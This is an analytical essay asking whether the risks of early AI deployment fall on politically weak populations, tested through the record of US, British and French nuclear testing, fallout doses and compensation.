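# Who bears the risk when frontier AI systems are first deployed at scale

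## The question and how to test it

Companies, armies and government agencies often put a new artificial intelligence (AI) system into routine use before they know how often it fails under real conditions. The people who use the system, and the people it is used on, then face a risk that nobody has measured. Some scholars, journalists and campaigners claim that this risk falls mainly on people with little political power, because they cannot refuse it. They argue that AI repeats an older pattern, in which the owners of new and unreliable technology first tried it on colonial subjects, prisoners, poor hospital patients and people living on distant weapons ranges. Legal scholars in the school called Third World Approaches to International Law (TWAIL) offer one explanation by tracing the inequalities of international law to colonial rule. The claim about risk covers many kinds of AI, from face-matching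 software to frontier AI systems, which are the most capable general-purpose models of their time and the products built on them.

Software firms routinely "beta-test", letting real users try an early version to find its faults. Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) make the claim most directly in *Decolonial AI*, where they argue that some organisations do this abroad because the other country has weak safeguards or because the law at home would forbid the test, a practice called "ethics dumping". Their main example is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy based in Britain, which by their account tried out election tools in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, intending to use them later in American and British elections. The Nigerian work came before Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign, which Cambridge Analytica worked for, but the Kenyan vote came a year after it, so Kenya cannot have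 been the trial run for that election. Weak data-protection law may still have let the company do more in Kenya than it could at home, but that is a different complaint from testing tools there for later use elsewhere.

Complaints about who bears the risk tend to mix three claims, about order, amount and remedy. The first is that weaker populations meet a technology before stronger ones do. The second is that weaker populations carry more of the risk whoever goes first, through heavier use, fewer checks or more frequent errors. The third is that they get less acknowledgement, investigation, compensation or clean-up.

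Any of these can be true without the others. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes two Latin American systems that exposed people heavily to risk but ended very differently. In Buenos Aires, civil-society groups went to court over a facial recognition system for catching fugitives. In 2022, court-ordered technical examinations showed that its operators had searched for more than 15,000 people not on the fugitive list, and the case ended with a ruling that the system was unconstitutional. In another country in the region, which the paper does not name, Galdon Clavell and Magaard's organisation, Eticas, audited a system that scores 3.9 million children for risk. Eticas delivered its findings in March 2020, but the bodies that commissioned the audit never published them.

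Each complaint also makes a causal claim, which is the harder part to prove because weak people can be harmed for reasons unrelated to their weakness.

### Why early versions fail

Going first matters only if early versions are worse than later ones. With AI they usually are, because of how the systems work.

Image recognition software labels what a picture shows, such as a tank, a face or a diseased leaf. Developers show many labelled examples to a network of simple connected units, rather than writing rules for what a tank looks like, and a training procedure adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the output is wrong. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that the first layers of such a network come to respond to edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces. The trained network can be excellent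 on pictures that resemble its examples and poor on others.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, learn from text in much the same way. Developers train a model on a very large amount of text until it predicts well what comes next, then refine it, partly by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. The model writes fluently whether or not the content is true. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that leading systems still gave false information at times and did worse in languages that were scarce in their training data. They also found that test scores tended to overstate how useful a system was in practice.

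A decision-support system proposes or ranks options for a person to approve. It may contain both of the other techniques. For example, an image model marks vehicles in drone footage, a language model condenses reports, and the software adds a site to a list of possible targets. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, name several such systems that armies already use, including the American Maven Smart System, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and Ukraine's Delta.

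One common cause of failure is unfamiliar data. The training data for the child-risk system that Eticas audited included no children aged 16 or 17 and none without information on their parents, yet the system scored such children every month. The system also had weaknesses that its headline figure did not show. The developers reported 0.94 on a standard measure of ranking, which means that if one picks at random a child whom the authorities later separated from the family and a child whom they did not, the model scores the first child higher 94 times in 100. But only about 3 children in 1,000 were separated, and the system raised an alert for the top 5 percent of scores, which caught 73 percent of the separations. A caseworker who hears "94 percent accurate" will not expect that, out of every 1,000 children, the system flagged about 50, of whom roughly two were later separated, and missed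 about one more.

Data also goes out of date. A model's training data ends at a certain date, and a database can still list a building under a use that ended years ago. Outdated data is one of the issues in the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Tools that look harmless can have the same problem. When Eticas assessed a landslide warning system in Rwanda, it recommended adding population and construction data so that the risk maps would reflect where people now live.

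The person who is supposed to catch an AI system's error may miss it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. This bias leads people to act on wrong advice, and also to do nothing because no alarm sounded. To measure the first effect, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 young people with some university education from nine countries. They showed each person a picture of an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and asked whether it was friendly or hostile. They then offered advice, sometimes wrong, from an "algorithm" or a "human analyst", and let people change their answer. In the easier rounds, where anyone could check the answer against a guide, the young people from the nine countries switched to the algorithm's wrong answer in 9.0 percent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 percent.

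Those percentages include the trials in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, the public adopted the machine's mistake in an estimated 18.2 percent of trials and the trained cadets in 8.3 percent, after adjustment. The test was a classroom exercise with no lives at stake, and it could not measure failures to act. People also reject correct advice. In 1988 the combat system of the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew overrode it and shot the aircraft down. With either kind of error, the operator makes the mistake and the person on the screen bears the harm.

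If poor or remote populations are underrepresented in training data, a system will make more errors on them. People with less power would then bear more risk, even if nobody decided that they should.

### Five questions

Medicine has dealt with a similar problem for longer. *The Belmont Report*, which a US national commission wrote in 1979 as a guide to research on human beings, asks who should receive the benefits of research and who should bear its burdens. The commission recalled that in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries the burden fell largely on poor patients in public wards, while private patients got most of the improved care. It also cited the Tuskegee study, in which researchers observed untreated syphilis in poor, rural Black men although the disease was by no means confined to them. Its concerns, carried over to technology, give five questions that one can put to any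 case:

1. Who chose the place and the people?
2. Who faced the risk first, and how heavily?
3. Who agreed to it?
4. Who gained?
5. Who got remedy afterwards?

The commission supplied a usable test for choosing research subjects. Researchers need a reason tied to the problem under study, and should not pick a group for its "easy availability", "compromised position" or "manipulability". A malaria drug trial belongs where there is malaria, but a headache pill trial has no such reason to take place in a prison.

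According to the commission, people agree to something only if they have the relevant information, understand it, and are free to refuse. They often lack that freedom. For example, Syrian refugees in Jordan can pay for groceries with an iris scan under a World Food Programme scheme. The Harvard International Review's *Tracing the Untraceable* reports that refugees technically have the right to refuse biometric scanning, but that scholars and advocates doubt they can truly consent.

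None of this binds an army or a software company. The commission wrote for biomedical and behavioural research, held that novelty alone does not turn a procedure into research, and expressly declined to set policy for social experiments. A government that installs a new system in a camp can call it administration rather than research. The five questions are therefore a standard for judging deployments, and a bad answer to one does not by itself show that anyone broke a rule.

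### Power between states and within them

Ariana Dongus, who reported on the Jordanian camps, argued in an interview with Ars Electronica, an Austrian arts institution, that the law in the global North requires tests before a technology goes on sale, whereas in the camps the refugees are the test subjects. This contrast is probably too simple. *Decolonial AI* warns against reducing the world to North and South, and two of its cases come from rich countries. In New Zealand, a government project to predict which children needed welfare intervention initially targeted Māori, the country's indigenous people. In New Orleans, the data company Palantir worked with the police to try out predictive software without public approval, and the resulting surveillance fell disproportionately on African Americans.

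The political scientist Virginia Eubanks makes the same point about class. People who hear that she writes about technology and poverty assume that she means lack of access. In an interview in EFF's *The End of Trust* (2019), a collection from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, she argued that poor communities tend instead to be the target of the newest and most invasive tools. One of her examples is a model in the Pittsburgh area that predicts child abuse and neglect, and which she accuses of mistaking poverty for bad parenting. The Latin American system behaved in a similar way, with scores that rose as parents' schooling and local incomes fell. Child-welfare software in countries of very different wealth thus bore down on the same sort of family. (Agencies have a partial answer to this. Poor families use more public services, so the state holds more records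 on them, and a model needs records.)

People can also live in a rich bloc without being citizens of it. Computer Weekly's *Greek authorities subject refugees to invasive surveillance* describes research based partly on interviews with 59 residents of a refugee camp in Greece. Although Greece is in the European Union, which has strict law on personal data, almost none of the interviewees recalled consenting to the use of their data. Molnar's *Technological Testing Grounds and Surveillance Sandboxes* describes other border experiments by wealthy governments, including AI lie detectors at European borders.

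The criterion is therefore whether a group can vote out the people who decide, sue them, embarrass them in the press, or leave. A minority in a rich country may have as few of these options as the citizens of a weak state have against a strong one, while elites in poor countries may have most of them. Lacking these options is not always permanent. Eubanks estimates that two-thirds of Americans will draw means-tested welfare at some point in their lives.

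### Other explanations

The simplest objection is that armies use new weapons where they are fighting, so the people who live there bear the risk whoever they are. Ukraine fits this explanation, since its own government chose to use immature tools on its own soil against a stronger invader. But location alone can't show whether war or power explains the harm, because strong states also choose whom to attack. A better indicator is how much error an army accepts. Kahn and colleagues, citing later press reporting on Lavender, conclude that its use reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. People set these levels and can set them differently for different populations. If an army demands the same certainty and checks wherever it fights, and would demand them near its own citizens, the war explains the harm. If it lowers its standard when the people at risk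 are foreigners without recourse, power explains at least part of the harm.

Planners of dangerous tests say instead that they look for remote places. Remoteness is a fair criterion, and remote places often have few inhabitants and little political influence. Planning records can show whether the planners considered equally empty land closer to home, why they rejected it, and whether they counted the people who lived on the site they chose. If they rejected a suitable site because its neighbours could object, remoteness does not explain their choice.

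For consumer products, we would expect the opposite order to the one the claim predicts, because rich people buy new things first. Bengio and colleagues estimate that more than 50 percent of people in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore use general-purpose AI, compared with probably less than 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A Ghanaian technology founder told Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, that technology companies prefer communities with smartphones, electricity and fast internet. This comes from only one of 14 interviews, but it agrees with the adoption figures. Lechuga López and Lara (2026), in *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, go further and argue that the main danger for the Global South, the poorer and mostly formerly colonised states, is exclusion. They predict that people without verifiable records will be overlooked as AI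 comes to allocate credit, insurance and contracts, but they do not test this conjecture.

Both accounts can be right, because a person can encounter AI as a customer or as someone it is used on. A farmer whom no chatbot company wants as a user may still appear in a drone's video feed or be scored by a welfare agency. Telling the explanations apart requires knowing whether the injured people had bought or chosen the product. If they had, harm should correlate with income and early adoption, but if they had not, adoption figures are little help in predicting who gets hurt.

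Uneven reporting is the most awkward rival explanation, since it affects the evidence for all the others. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. Latin American governments alone have at least 234 known algorithms. A UK government study counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in the UK alone. Galdon Clavell and Magaard run an auditing organisation and want funders to pay for more audits, but the shortage they describe is hard to dispute. Harm in poor countries therefore probably goes unrecorded, so a simple count of known incidents would make the claim look weaker than it is. Reporting can also be biased in the other direction, because journalists and human rights groups go to wars and refugee camps expecting abuses, while few people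 investigate a routine failure in a Danish tax office.

Counts of incidents are therefore weak evidence in either direction. Rates are better evidence if somebody has inspected both places with the same care. A single programme in which one government exposed two populations of unequal power to the same technology is better still, because we can use its records to compare the doses, warnings and compensation each population received. The United States ran such a programme when it tested nuclear weapons in both the Marshall Islands and Nevada.

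## American nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands and Nevada

The United States exploded the first nuclear bomb in New Mexico in July 1945, in a test called Trinity. Between 1946 and 1958 it exploded 67 more in the Marshall Islands, a group of Pacific atolls about halfway between Hawaii and the Philippines. From 1951 to 1962 it also exploded about 100 bombs above ground in the Nevada desert. The Marshall Islands bombs had a combined yield of about 108 megatons, equal to 108 million tons of TNT. *Marshall Islands nuclear victims still seek justice 80 years after testing began* (Pacific Islands News Association, 2026) puts this at more than 7,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The Nevada bombs had a combined yield of about 1 megaton, roughly a hundredth as much as those in the Marshall Islands.

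Residents of New Mexico were exposed to nuclear fallout before any Pacific islander was, so the order of the test sites counts against the simplest version of the claim about risk.

### Why the planners chose these places

For the 1946 tests, the Navy wanted a site with a sheltered anchorage for target ships, predictable winds, a bomber base within range and few inhabitants. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, an American campaign group, quotes an official's testimony to Congress: "Above all, it had to be away from population centers of U.S." The site also had to be under American control. Bikini, an atoll with 167 inhabitants, met the requirements for both distance and control.

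By 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, had a study of possible test sites in the continental United States, but it decided against using one unless a national emergency arose, partly because it expected public alarm. The Korean War was such an emergency. A Pacific test took a fleet and months of preparation, and the military might need the ships elsewhere. Officials compared sites in New Mexico, Utah, Nevada and coastal North Carolina, and President Truman approved Nevada in December 1950. The government already controlled the land, though the Western Shoshone claimed it, and still do, under an 1863 treaty. The site was also close to the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, and the wind usually blew east, away from Los Angeles and Las Vegas and towards the small towns of Utah.

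The United States tested only its smaller bombs in Nevada. The largest one exploded above ground there yielded 74 kilotons, while Bravo, the largest Pacific test, yielded 15 megatons, about 200 times as much. Officials said no American desert was big enough to contain the fallout from a hydrogen bomb. That is a good reason for keeping such bombs out of Nevada, but it doesn't show that the islands were safe. People lived downwind there too, though far fewer of them, and none of them voted in American elections. Planning records, proposed earlier as a way to tell whether planners chose a site for its remoteness or for its residents' lack of power, give mixed evidence here. Fear of public opinion kept the tests out of the country until 1950, but cost and speed then outweighed that fear for bombs of moderate size.

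### The legal status of the islands

American forces captured the Marshall Islands from Japan in 1944, and the islands were under military occupation when the first two Bikini tests took place in July 1946. *Comments to OHCHR's Report on Addressing the Challenges and Barriers*, a submission to the UN human rights office (OHCHR) by the international lawyers Salvadego and Marconi, explains that the Hague Regulations of 1907 forbade an occupier to confiscate private property and allowed it only to administer public property, not to use it up.

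On 2 April 1947 the islands became part of a United Nations trust territory administered by the United States. A trusteeship was supposed to prepare a people for self-government. This was the only one designated "strategic", and Article 5 of the agreement let the United States use the territory to maintain international peace and security. Article 6 also required it to protect the inhabitants' health and to protect them against the loss of their lands and resources.

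Lawyers still dispute how Articles 5 and 6 fit together. No treaty of the time banned nuclear tests, and in 1954 the American lawyers Myres McDougal and Norbert Schlei published a well-known defence of the hydrogen bomb tests as lawful security measures. Salvadego and Marconi accept that Article 5 allowed broad military use but deny that it cancelled Article 6. On their reading, the tests arguably broke the agreement where the United States could foresee heavy exposure, forced people off their land for long periods, or took too few precautions. This seems the better reading, because Article 6 would otherwise have no effect in the only trust territory where military use was likely, but no court has ruled on it.

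Enforcement was weak because the Security Council supervised strategic territories and the United States could veto its decisions. Oversight of most matters, but not security, later passed to another UN body, the Trusteeship Council. In 1954, Marshallese petitioners asked the UN to stop the tests at once. The Trusteeship Council heard them on 20 August 1954, but the tests went on until 1958 (UN Human Rights Council, 2022). Scholars in the Third World Approaches to International Law (TWAIL) movement, such as Anghie (2017) in *Politic, Cautious, and Meticulous*, stress that the islanders suffered while nominally under UN protection.

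### How fallout harms people

A nuclear explosion splits uranium or plutonium atoms into lighter atoms, many of them radioactive. If the bomb goes off near the ground, it sucks up soil or coral, and the radioactive fragments stick to this debris and fall with it over the following hours and days. The particles burn the skin on contact and give off gamma rays that pass through the whole body.

People also swallow radioactive fallout in food and milk. Iodine-131 settles on pasture, passes into cows' milk and collects in the thyroid, a gland in the neck. It loses half its radioactivity every eight days. Small children receive the largest thyroid doses because their glands are small and they drink a lot of milk. Caesium-137 takes 30 years to lose half its radioactivity, and plants absorb it in place of potassium, so coconuts can be unsafe to eat even on an island that looks clean.

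Scientists measure the energy that radiation leaves in the body in grays. One gray over a short time makes many people ill, and about four grays kill roughly half of those who go untreated. Lower doses cause no immediate illness but raise the chance of cancer years later. Doctors usually cannot tell a cancer that fallout caused from any other, so researchers estimate the number for a whole population:

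extra cancers = number of people × average dose × extra risk per unit of dose

The risk figure comes mainly from studies of survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Under the formula, a small dose to very many people can cause more cancers than a large dose to a few, even though each of the few is in much greater danger.

### Bikini, Enewetak, Rongelap and Utrik

In February 1946 Commodore Ben Wyatt, the American military governor, asked the people of Bikini to leave their atoll "for the good of mankind and to end all wars". Film crews recorded a staged version of the request for American audiences. The islanders agreed, but by the *Belmont* standard this was hardly consent. They did not know what the bombs would do to the atoll, and they probably could not have refused the military that occupied it.

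The Navy moved the people of Bikini to Rongerik, where food ran short, and in 1948 to Kili, an island with no lagoon to fish in. In 1968 President Johnson announced that Bikini was safe, and some families went back. In 1978 the government moved them off again because caesium was building up in their bodies.

The people of Enewetak left in December 1947 for Ujelang, a smaller and more isolated atoll. In 1956 the United States gave them $25,000 in cash and promised a $150,000 trust fund in return for future use of their home. They went back in 1980, after soldiers had scraped up contaminated soil and sealed part of it under a concrete dome on Runit Island.

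Rongelap and Utrik lie east of Bikini and were not test sites. The Navy moved the Rongelap people away as a precaution before the 1946 tests, which used bombs of about 20 kilotons. It left them where they were before the Bravo test on 1 March 1954, although it expected a yield of about 6 megatons. The yield was two and a half times that, and a white powder of radioactive coral fell on Rongelap within hours. The military evacuated 28 American servicemen from a weather station on nearby Rongerik on 2 March, the people of Rongelap on 3 March and the people of Utrik on 4 March. It did not evacuate Ailuk, reportedly because it underestimated the danger.

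The size of the explosion did surprise everyone, as the official defence says, and the fallout also hit American servicemen and the 23-man crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. But the surprise does not explain why the planners had left Rongelap occupied. Salvadego and Marconi cite a study for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency as evidence that the planners already knew civilians would receive more than the permitted dose without an evacuation. The planners also had a warning from Nevada, where a 32-kiloton bomb in May 1953 had dropped heavy fallout on St George, Utah, more than 100 miles away.

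Within about a week of the Bravo test, a medical team was examining the evacuees in what became Project 4.1, a study of how people respond to fallout radiation. The doctors recorded burns, hair loss and falling blood counts, and also treated the evacuees. Government scientists kept examining the islanders for decades.

At a 1956 meeting on whether to collect radiation data on the Marshall Islanders, Merril Eisenbud, a health official at the Atomic Energy Commission, remarked that they were "more like us than the mice". In 1957 the Commission let the people of Rongelap return to their island, which was still contaminated. The next year Robert Conard, the physician in charge, wrote that their living there offered a "most valuable ecological radiation study on human beings". They left in 1985 on a Greenpeace ship, fearing for their children.

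Tamil Guardian's *Marshall Islands still waiting for justice 80 years after US nuclear tests* (2026) reports that the Marshallese delegation told the UN Human Rights Council in October 2026 that the United States had experimented on its people without their consent. Some Marshallese also suspect that the exposure was deliberate. In 1995 a US presidential advisory committee found no evidence of that, but it did find that doctors had blurred the line between treatment and research. The public record supports the weaker charge about Project 4.1. The Americans probably did not irradiate the islanders in order to study them, but they studied them afterwards without proper consent and let them return to a place where the exposure continued.

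#### Doses and cancers

The first dose estimate for Rongelap, based on radiation readings taken after the evacuation, was about 1.75 grays to the whole body, compared with about 0.14 on Utrik. In 2010, researchers at the US National Cancer Institute published a fuller reconstruction using soil samples, old instrument readings and urine collected from evacuees in 1954. They estimated that adults on Rongelap received about 1.6 grays from radiation outside the body and about 7.6 grays to the thyroid, mostly from what they ate and drank. Most of the Rongelap children who were under ten in 1954 developed thyroid growths. Lekoj Anjain, who was one year old in 1954, died of leukaemia in 1972.

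In 2004 the Institute projected that fallout would cause about 530 extra cancers among the roughly 14,000 Marshallese alive in 1954, with about half still to appear. Its 2010 study lowered the estimate to about 170 among some 25,000 people who had lived in the islands between 1948 and 1970, compared with about 10,600 cancers that would have occurred anyway. The effect differed greatly between atolls. Fallout accounted for an estimated 55 percent of all cancers among the 82 people caught on Rongelap and neighbouring Ailinginae (range 28 to 69 percent), 10 percent on Utrik (2.4 to 22 percent) and under 1 percent in the southern atolls, where most Marshallese lived.

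Many Marshallese do not trust these figures, which come from the government that ran the tests. The Marshallese government argued in a 2000 petition to Congress that fallout had spread more widely than the United States had disclosed. The United States has released more than 14,000 records since then, but in 2026 OHCHR was still asking it to declassify exposure data. The lower cancer estimate is based on better measurements than the earlier one, but records that remain secret could change it.

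### Downwind of Nevada and Trinity

The Commission told people near the Nevada site that there was no danger. It tried to test only when the wind would not carry fallout over Las Vegas or Los Angeles, so the fallout went over ranches, small towns and Native American reservations to the north and east instead. Some Native American families may have received higher doses than their neighbours because they ate more wild game, including rabbits that had grazed on contaminated plants. Researchers at the University of Utah later traced 2,473 people who had been schoolchildren in Utah, Nevada and Arizona, and estimated their thyroid doses from where they had lived and where their milk had come from. In 1993 they reported that the Utah children had received an average of 0.17 grays, with a highest dose of 4.6, and that thyroid tumours were more common among the children with high doses.

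Fallout travelled far beyond Utah. In 1983 Congress ordered a study of iodine-131, which the National Cancer Institute published in 1997. The researchers used old measurements of fallout caught on sticky film at up to about 100 stations around the country to estimate how much iodine each of 90 tests deposited in every county. They then traced the iodine from grass to cows, through the dairy trade and into people's thyroids. The estimated average thyroid dose for the 160 million Americans of the time was about 0.02 grays, and small children received several times more than adults in the same place. Some of the highest county averages, at 0.09 to 0.16 grays, were in Idaho and Montana, hundreds of miles from the test site.

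The Institute estimated that 11,300 to 212,000 thyroid cancers would result, with a central estimate of 49,000. The range is wide because both the doses and the risk from a small dose of iodine-131 are uncertain. In a 1999 review, the Institute of Medicine considered the higher part of the range less likely and warned against using county averages to judge any one person's risk.

Nearly everyone in the United States was exposed, but the heaviest doses went to children who drank fresh milk in the rural West. They were politically weak in a different way from the Marshallese, because their parents could vote and sue but did not know there was anything to object to. Eastman Kodak did know, because fallout was spoiling its film, and it complained. The Atomic Energy Commission agreed to warn the film industry of coming tests but did not warn dairy farmers. This suggests that having information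 and a lawyer mattered as much as citizenship.

The army kept the Trinity test secret and did not warn or evacuate anyone, although ranching families, many of them Hispanic, lived within about 20 miles. They drank rainwater from cisterns and milk from their own animals. In 2020, National Cancer Institute researchers estimated that Trinity had caused perhaps several hundred cancers in New Mexico, most of them in the thyroid. Measurements from 1945 are sparse, so the researchers relied partly on interviews about what people ate and drank at the time.

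The table sets the two main programmes side by side, using the Institute's 2010 figures for the islands.

| | Marshall Islands | Nevada |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 67 | about 100 above ground |
| Total yield | about 108 megatons | about 1 megaton |
| People in the estimate | about 25,000 | about 160 million |
| Extra cancers | about 170 (all types) | 11,300 to 212,000 (thyroid only) |
| Extra cancers per 100,000 people | about 680 | 7 to 133 |

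The Nevada tests probably caused many more cancers in total, but the average Marshallese person ran a far greater risk. Using the central estimate for Nevada, individual risk was about 22 times higher in the islands, with a range of 5 to nearly 100 times. That gap would narrow somewhat if the Nevada figure included other cancers. The gap in risk is smaller than the hundredfold gap in yield because most Pacific fallout landed in the sea and most islanders lived south of the test sites. The cancer figures also leave out the loss of land. The people of Bikini and Rongelap still cannot live on their home atolls 80 years later, and Nevada's fallout caused no comparable displacement of whole communities.

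### Compensation

Neither population ultimately won compensation in court. Downwinders in Utah won a trial in 1984, but an appeals court overturned the verdict in 1987, ruling that the government could not be sued over policy decisions of this kind. Marshallese plaintiffs had 14 cases pending before the US Court of Claims when their government and the United States signed a settlement in 1983. It took effect in 1986 as part of the Compact of Free Association, the treaty that made the islands self-governing in partnership with the United States. The settlement closed American courts to all claims from the tests, and the judges dismissed the cases without deciding whether the compensation was adequate.

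The settlement provided $150 million for a fund and set up a Nuclear Claims Tribunal, with $45.75 million to pay its awards over 15 years. The tribunal assessed claims at more than $2.3 billion, so the money set aside for awards covered about 2 percent. Salvadego and Marconi question whether a new government could validly give up its citizens' individual claims while negotiating an end to trusteeship with the state that had run the tests.

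The Congressional Research Service found that the tribunal had paid about $73 million of the roughly $96 million it awarded for illness, or about three-quarters, after drawing more from the fund than its original allotment. For land, it had awarded well over $2 billion, including about $1 billion to Rongelap and $563 million to Bikini, but had paid less than $4 million.

American downwinders had to wait until 1990 for a compensation scheme, four years longer than the Marshallese. The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA) originally paid $50,000 to people who had lived in certain counties of Utah, Nevada and Arizona and later developed one of a list of cancers. According to the Justice Department's web page *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* (2014), claimants need to show only their diagnosis and that they were in a covered area at the relevant time, not that fallout caused their illness.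 On paper, the Marshallese tribunal treated cancer patients in much the same way, using a similar list of illnesses and requiring no proof of cause.

The two programs differed in what happened when the money ran out. RECA's fund was empty by 2000, and the Justice Department sent successful claimants letters acknowledging a debt it could not pay. Congress voted more money in 2001 and then made the payments automatic. The Marshallese tribunal ran short in the same decade, and its government filed the 2000 petition under a clause that let it ask for more if new damage came to light but expressly left Congress free to pay nothing. In 2004 the State Department concluded that the new evidence did not meet the clause's conditions, and Congress has not paid. Congress thus faced two similar shortfalls at about the same time and covered the one that affected its own voters. Of the contrasts I find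 in the record, this one best isolates the effect of political power.

The comparison is imperfect because the American claims were smaller and mostly for illness, while the Marshallese petition was largely about land and clean-up, which RECA does not cover for anyone. The State Department also counts more than $600 million in total spending on the affected atolls, including resettlement and health care. Some of that money did not reach the people it was for. PINA's *Trump-era officials under fire as nuclear fund for Bikini islanders is squandered* (2023) reports that in 2017 the US Interior Department gave up its control over a resettlement fund of about $59 million, and that the local council had spent nearly all of it by early 2023. Poor management partly explains that failure, but it cannot explain why the tribunal had only 2 percent of the money it needed.

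Citizenship did not guarantee payment either. RECA left out the people downwind of Trinity for 35 years, although New Mexico was represented in Congress, and the law lapsed in 2024. Congress revived it in July 2025, raised the payment for downwinders to $100,000 and extended coverage to all of New Mexico, Idaho and Utah. It also added people who had lived near certain sites contaminated by waste from the wartime bomb project. By 17 November 2026, 16 months later, the government had approved over 14,000 of more than 67,000 new claims and awarded more than $1 billion to downwinders, uranium workers and others, according to the Justice Department (2026). That is over 20 times the sum the 1986 settlement set aside for the tribunal's awards, or about seven times after adjusting for inflation. WBAP's *Nearly 50,000 Nuclear Exposure Claims Pending As DOJ Approves $859M* (2026) reported the backlog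 in October.

The Marshall Islands made further nuclear compensation a priority in the compact negotiations that began in 2022. The new compact, in effect since 2024, provides about $2.3 billion in general aid over 20 years, including $700 million for a trust fund that can help the affected atolls. The total happens to match the tribunal's unpaid awards but does not settle them. The compact also repeats that the 1986 agreement was a full settlement. The United States has never formally apologised. When OHCHR presented its latest report on the tests in October 2026, the Marshallese delegation asked how there could be justice when those responsible called the matter settled. The United States, which had left the Human Rights Council the year before, did not take part.

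*A Major New RECA Expansion Bill Is Here* (Obee, 2026) describes a bill before Congress that James Moylan introduced in August 2026. Moylan is the House delegate for Guam, an American territory, and can introduce bills but has no final vote on them. His bill would raise payments to $150,000 and extend coverage to Guam and to the veterans who cleaned up Enewetak in the 1970s. Obee does not list the people of Enewetak among those the bill would add.

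## British, French, Soviet and Chinese nuclear tests

Britain, France, the Soviet Union and China also tested their bombs far from their capitals. The legal scholar Hennaoui, in *The Global South's challenge to nuclear colonialism*, argues that nuclear states chose colonised or marginalised territories. Comparing the four countries helps to distinguish colonised from marginalised territories, because the Soviet Union and China tested inside their own borders.

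| Site | Years | In the air, on the surface or under water | Underground | Who governed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 1952–57 | 12 | 0 | Australia |
| Malden and Kiritimati | 1957–58 | 9 | 0 | Britain |
| Algerian Sahara | 1960–66 | 4 | 13 | France, then Algeria from July 1962 |
| French Polynesia | 1966–96 | 46 | 147 | France |
| Semipalatinsk | 1949–89 | 116 | 340 | Soviet Union (Kazakhstan) |
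| Novaya Zemlya | 1955–90 | 91 | 39 | Soviet Union (Russia) |
| Lop Nur | 1964–96 | 23 | 22 | China (Xinjiang) |

### Britain in Australia and the Pacific

Britain had no empty land of its own large enough for nuclear tests. Its planners considered American test grounds and a site near Churchill, in northern Canada, before the prime minister, Clement Attlee, asked Australia to host them in 1950. His Australian counterpart, Robert Menzies, agreed without consulting his cabinet.

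Australia is an imperfect example of colonial testing because it was a self-governing democracy. But the people who lived nearest the two desert sites, Emu Field and Maralinga, were Aboriginal, and most Aboriginal Australians could not vote in federal elections until 1962. The authorities moved many of them south to Yalata, near the coast, and left a few patrol officers to warn the others across an enormous area. When one officer, Walter MacDougall, protested on their behalf, a senior government scientist complained that he was putting "a handful of natives" ahead of the Commonwealth. In May 1957, soldiers at Maralinga found a family of four who had camped beside a bomb crater.

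An Australian royal commission concluded in 1985 that the British had fired a bomb in October 1953 in winds that made dangerous fallout likely. Aboriginal witnesses described a black mist that rolled over their camps afterwards. The commission accepted that fallout had reached them and might have made some of them ill for a time, but nobody had measured their doses, so it could not say whether the mist did lasting harm. Government scientists later put the average dose across Australia at about 0.07 millisieverts, which is no guide to what these families received. (The sievert adjusts the gray for the type of radiation and the organs it reaches. For gamma rays over the whole body the two are equal, and a millisievert is a thousandth of a sievert.)

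Australia's prime minister, Robert Menzies, would not allow hydrogen bomb tests on Australian soil. Britain therefore asked New Zealand for the Kermadec Islands, whose only residents were weather station staff. New Zealand's prime minister, Sidney Holland, refused, partly because he feared how voters would react. Britain then exploded nine bombs, the largest yielding about 3 megatons, at two of its own Pacific possessions. Malden was uninhabited, but a few hundred Gilbertese plantation workers and their families lived on Kiritimati, then called Christmas Island. The authorities kept the islanders on ships offshore during some tests and gathered them on land during others.

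In 1993 Britain paid £20 million towards cleaning up Maralinga, where smaller experiments had scattered plutonium until 1963. The whole cleanup cost Australia about A$108 million. Australia, not Britain, paid the Maralinga people A$13.5 million in compensation. Britain has no compensation scheme for the islanders of Kiritimati.

### France in the Sahara

*Rapport fait au nom de la commission de la défense nationale* (Le Gac and Reid Arbelot, 2026), by two French deputies who led a parliamentary inquiry into the tests, lists the criteria for choosing a site. Low population density came first, followed by access for heavy equipment, suitable ground and favourable winds. Planners applying these criteria chose the Algerian Sahara, although Algerians had been fighting for independence since 1954.

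France exploded four bombs above ground near the oasis of Reggane in 1960 and 1961. Ghana froze French assets in protest and Nigeria broke off diplomatic relations. France then moved to tunnels at In Ekker, in the Hoggar mountains, where Tuareg herders lived. At least four of the 13 tunnel tests leaked. The worst leak, from the Béryl test of May 1962, sent a radioactive cloud over French soldiers and two visiting ministers. The Defence Ministry later estimated, from few measurements, that the most exposed nomads, about 240 people, had received up to 2.5 millisieverts.

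France continued nuclear testing in Algeria for almost four years after the country became independent in July 1962. The published terms of the Évian Accords, the peace agreement of March 1962, only allowed France to use certain airfields, sites and military installations. Secret annexes allowed it to carry out underground nuclear tests for five years. Eleven of the 17 Saharan tests took place after independence. Algeria's negotiators had consented to them, as the Marshallese never did, but the people around In Ekker had not seen the terms and so could not object to them.

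Le Gac and Reid Arbelot attribute the departure from Algeria to technical needs. France wanted a hydrogen bomb and did not yet know how to test one underground. Algerian independence had also closed the Sahara to the large atmospheric tests that France now needed, because the annexes covered only underground tests. The government chose Polynesia on 27 July 1962, three weeks after Algeria became independent.

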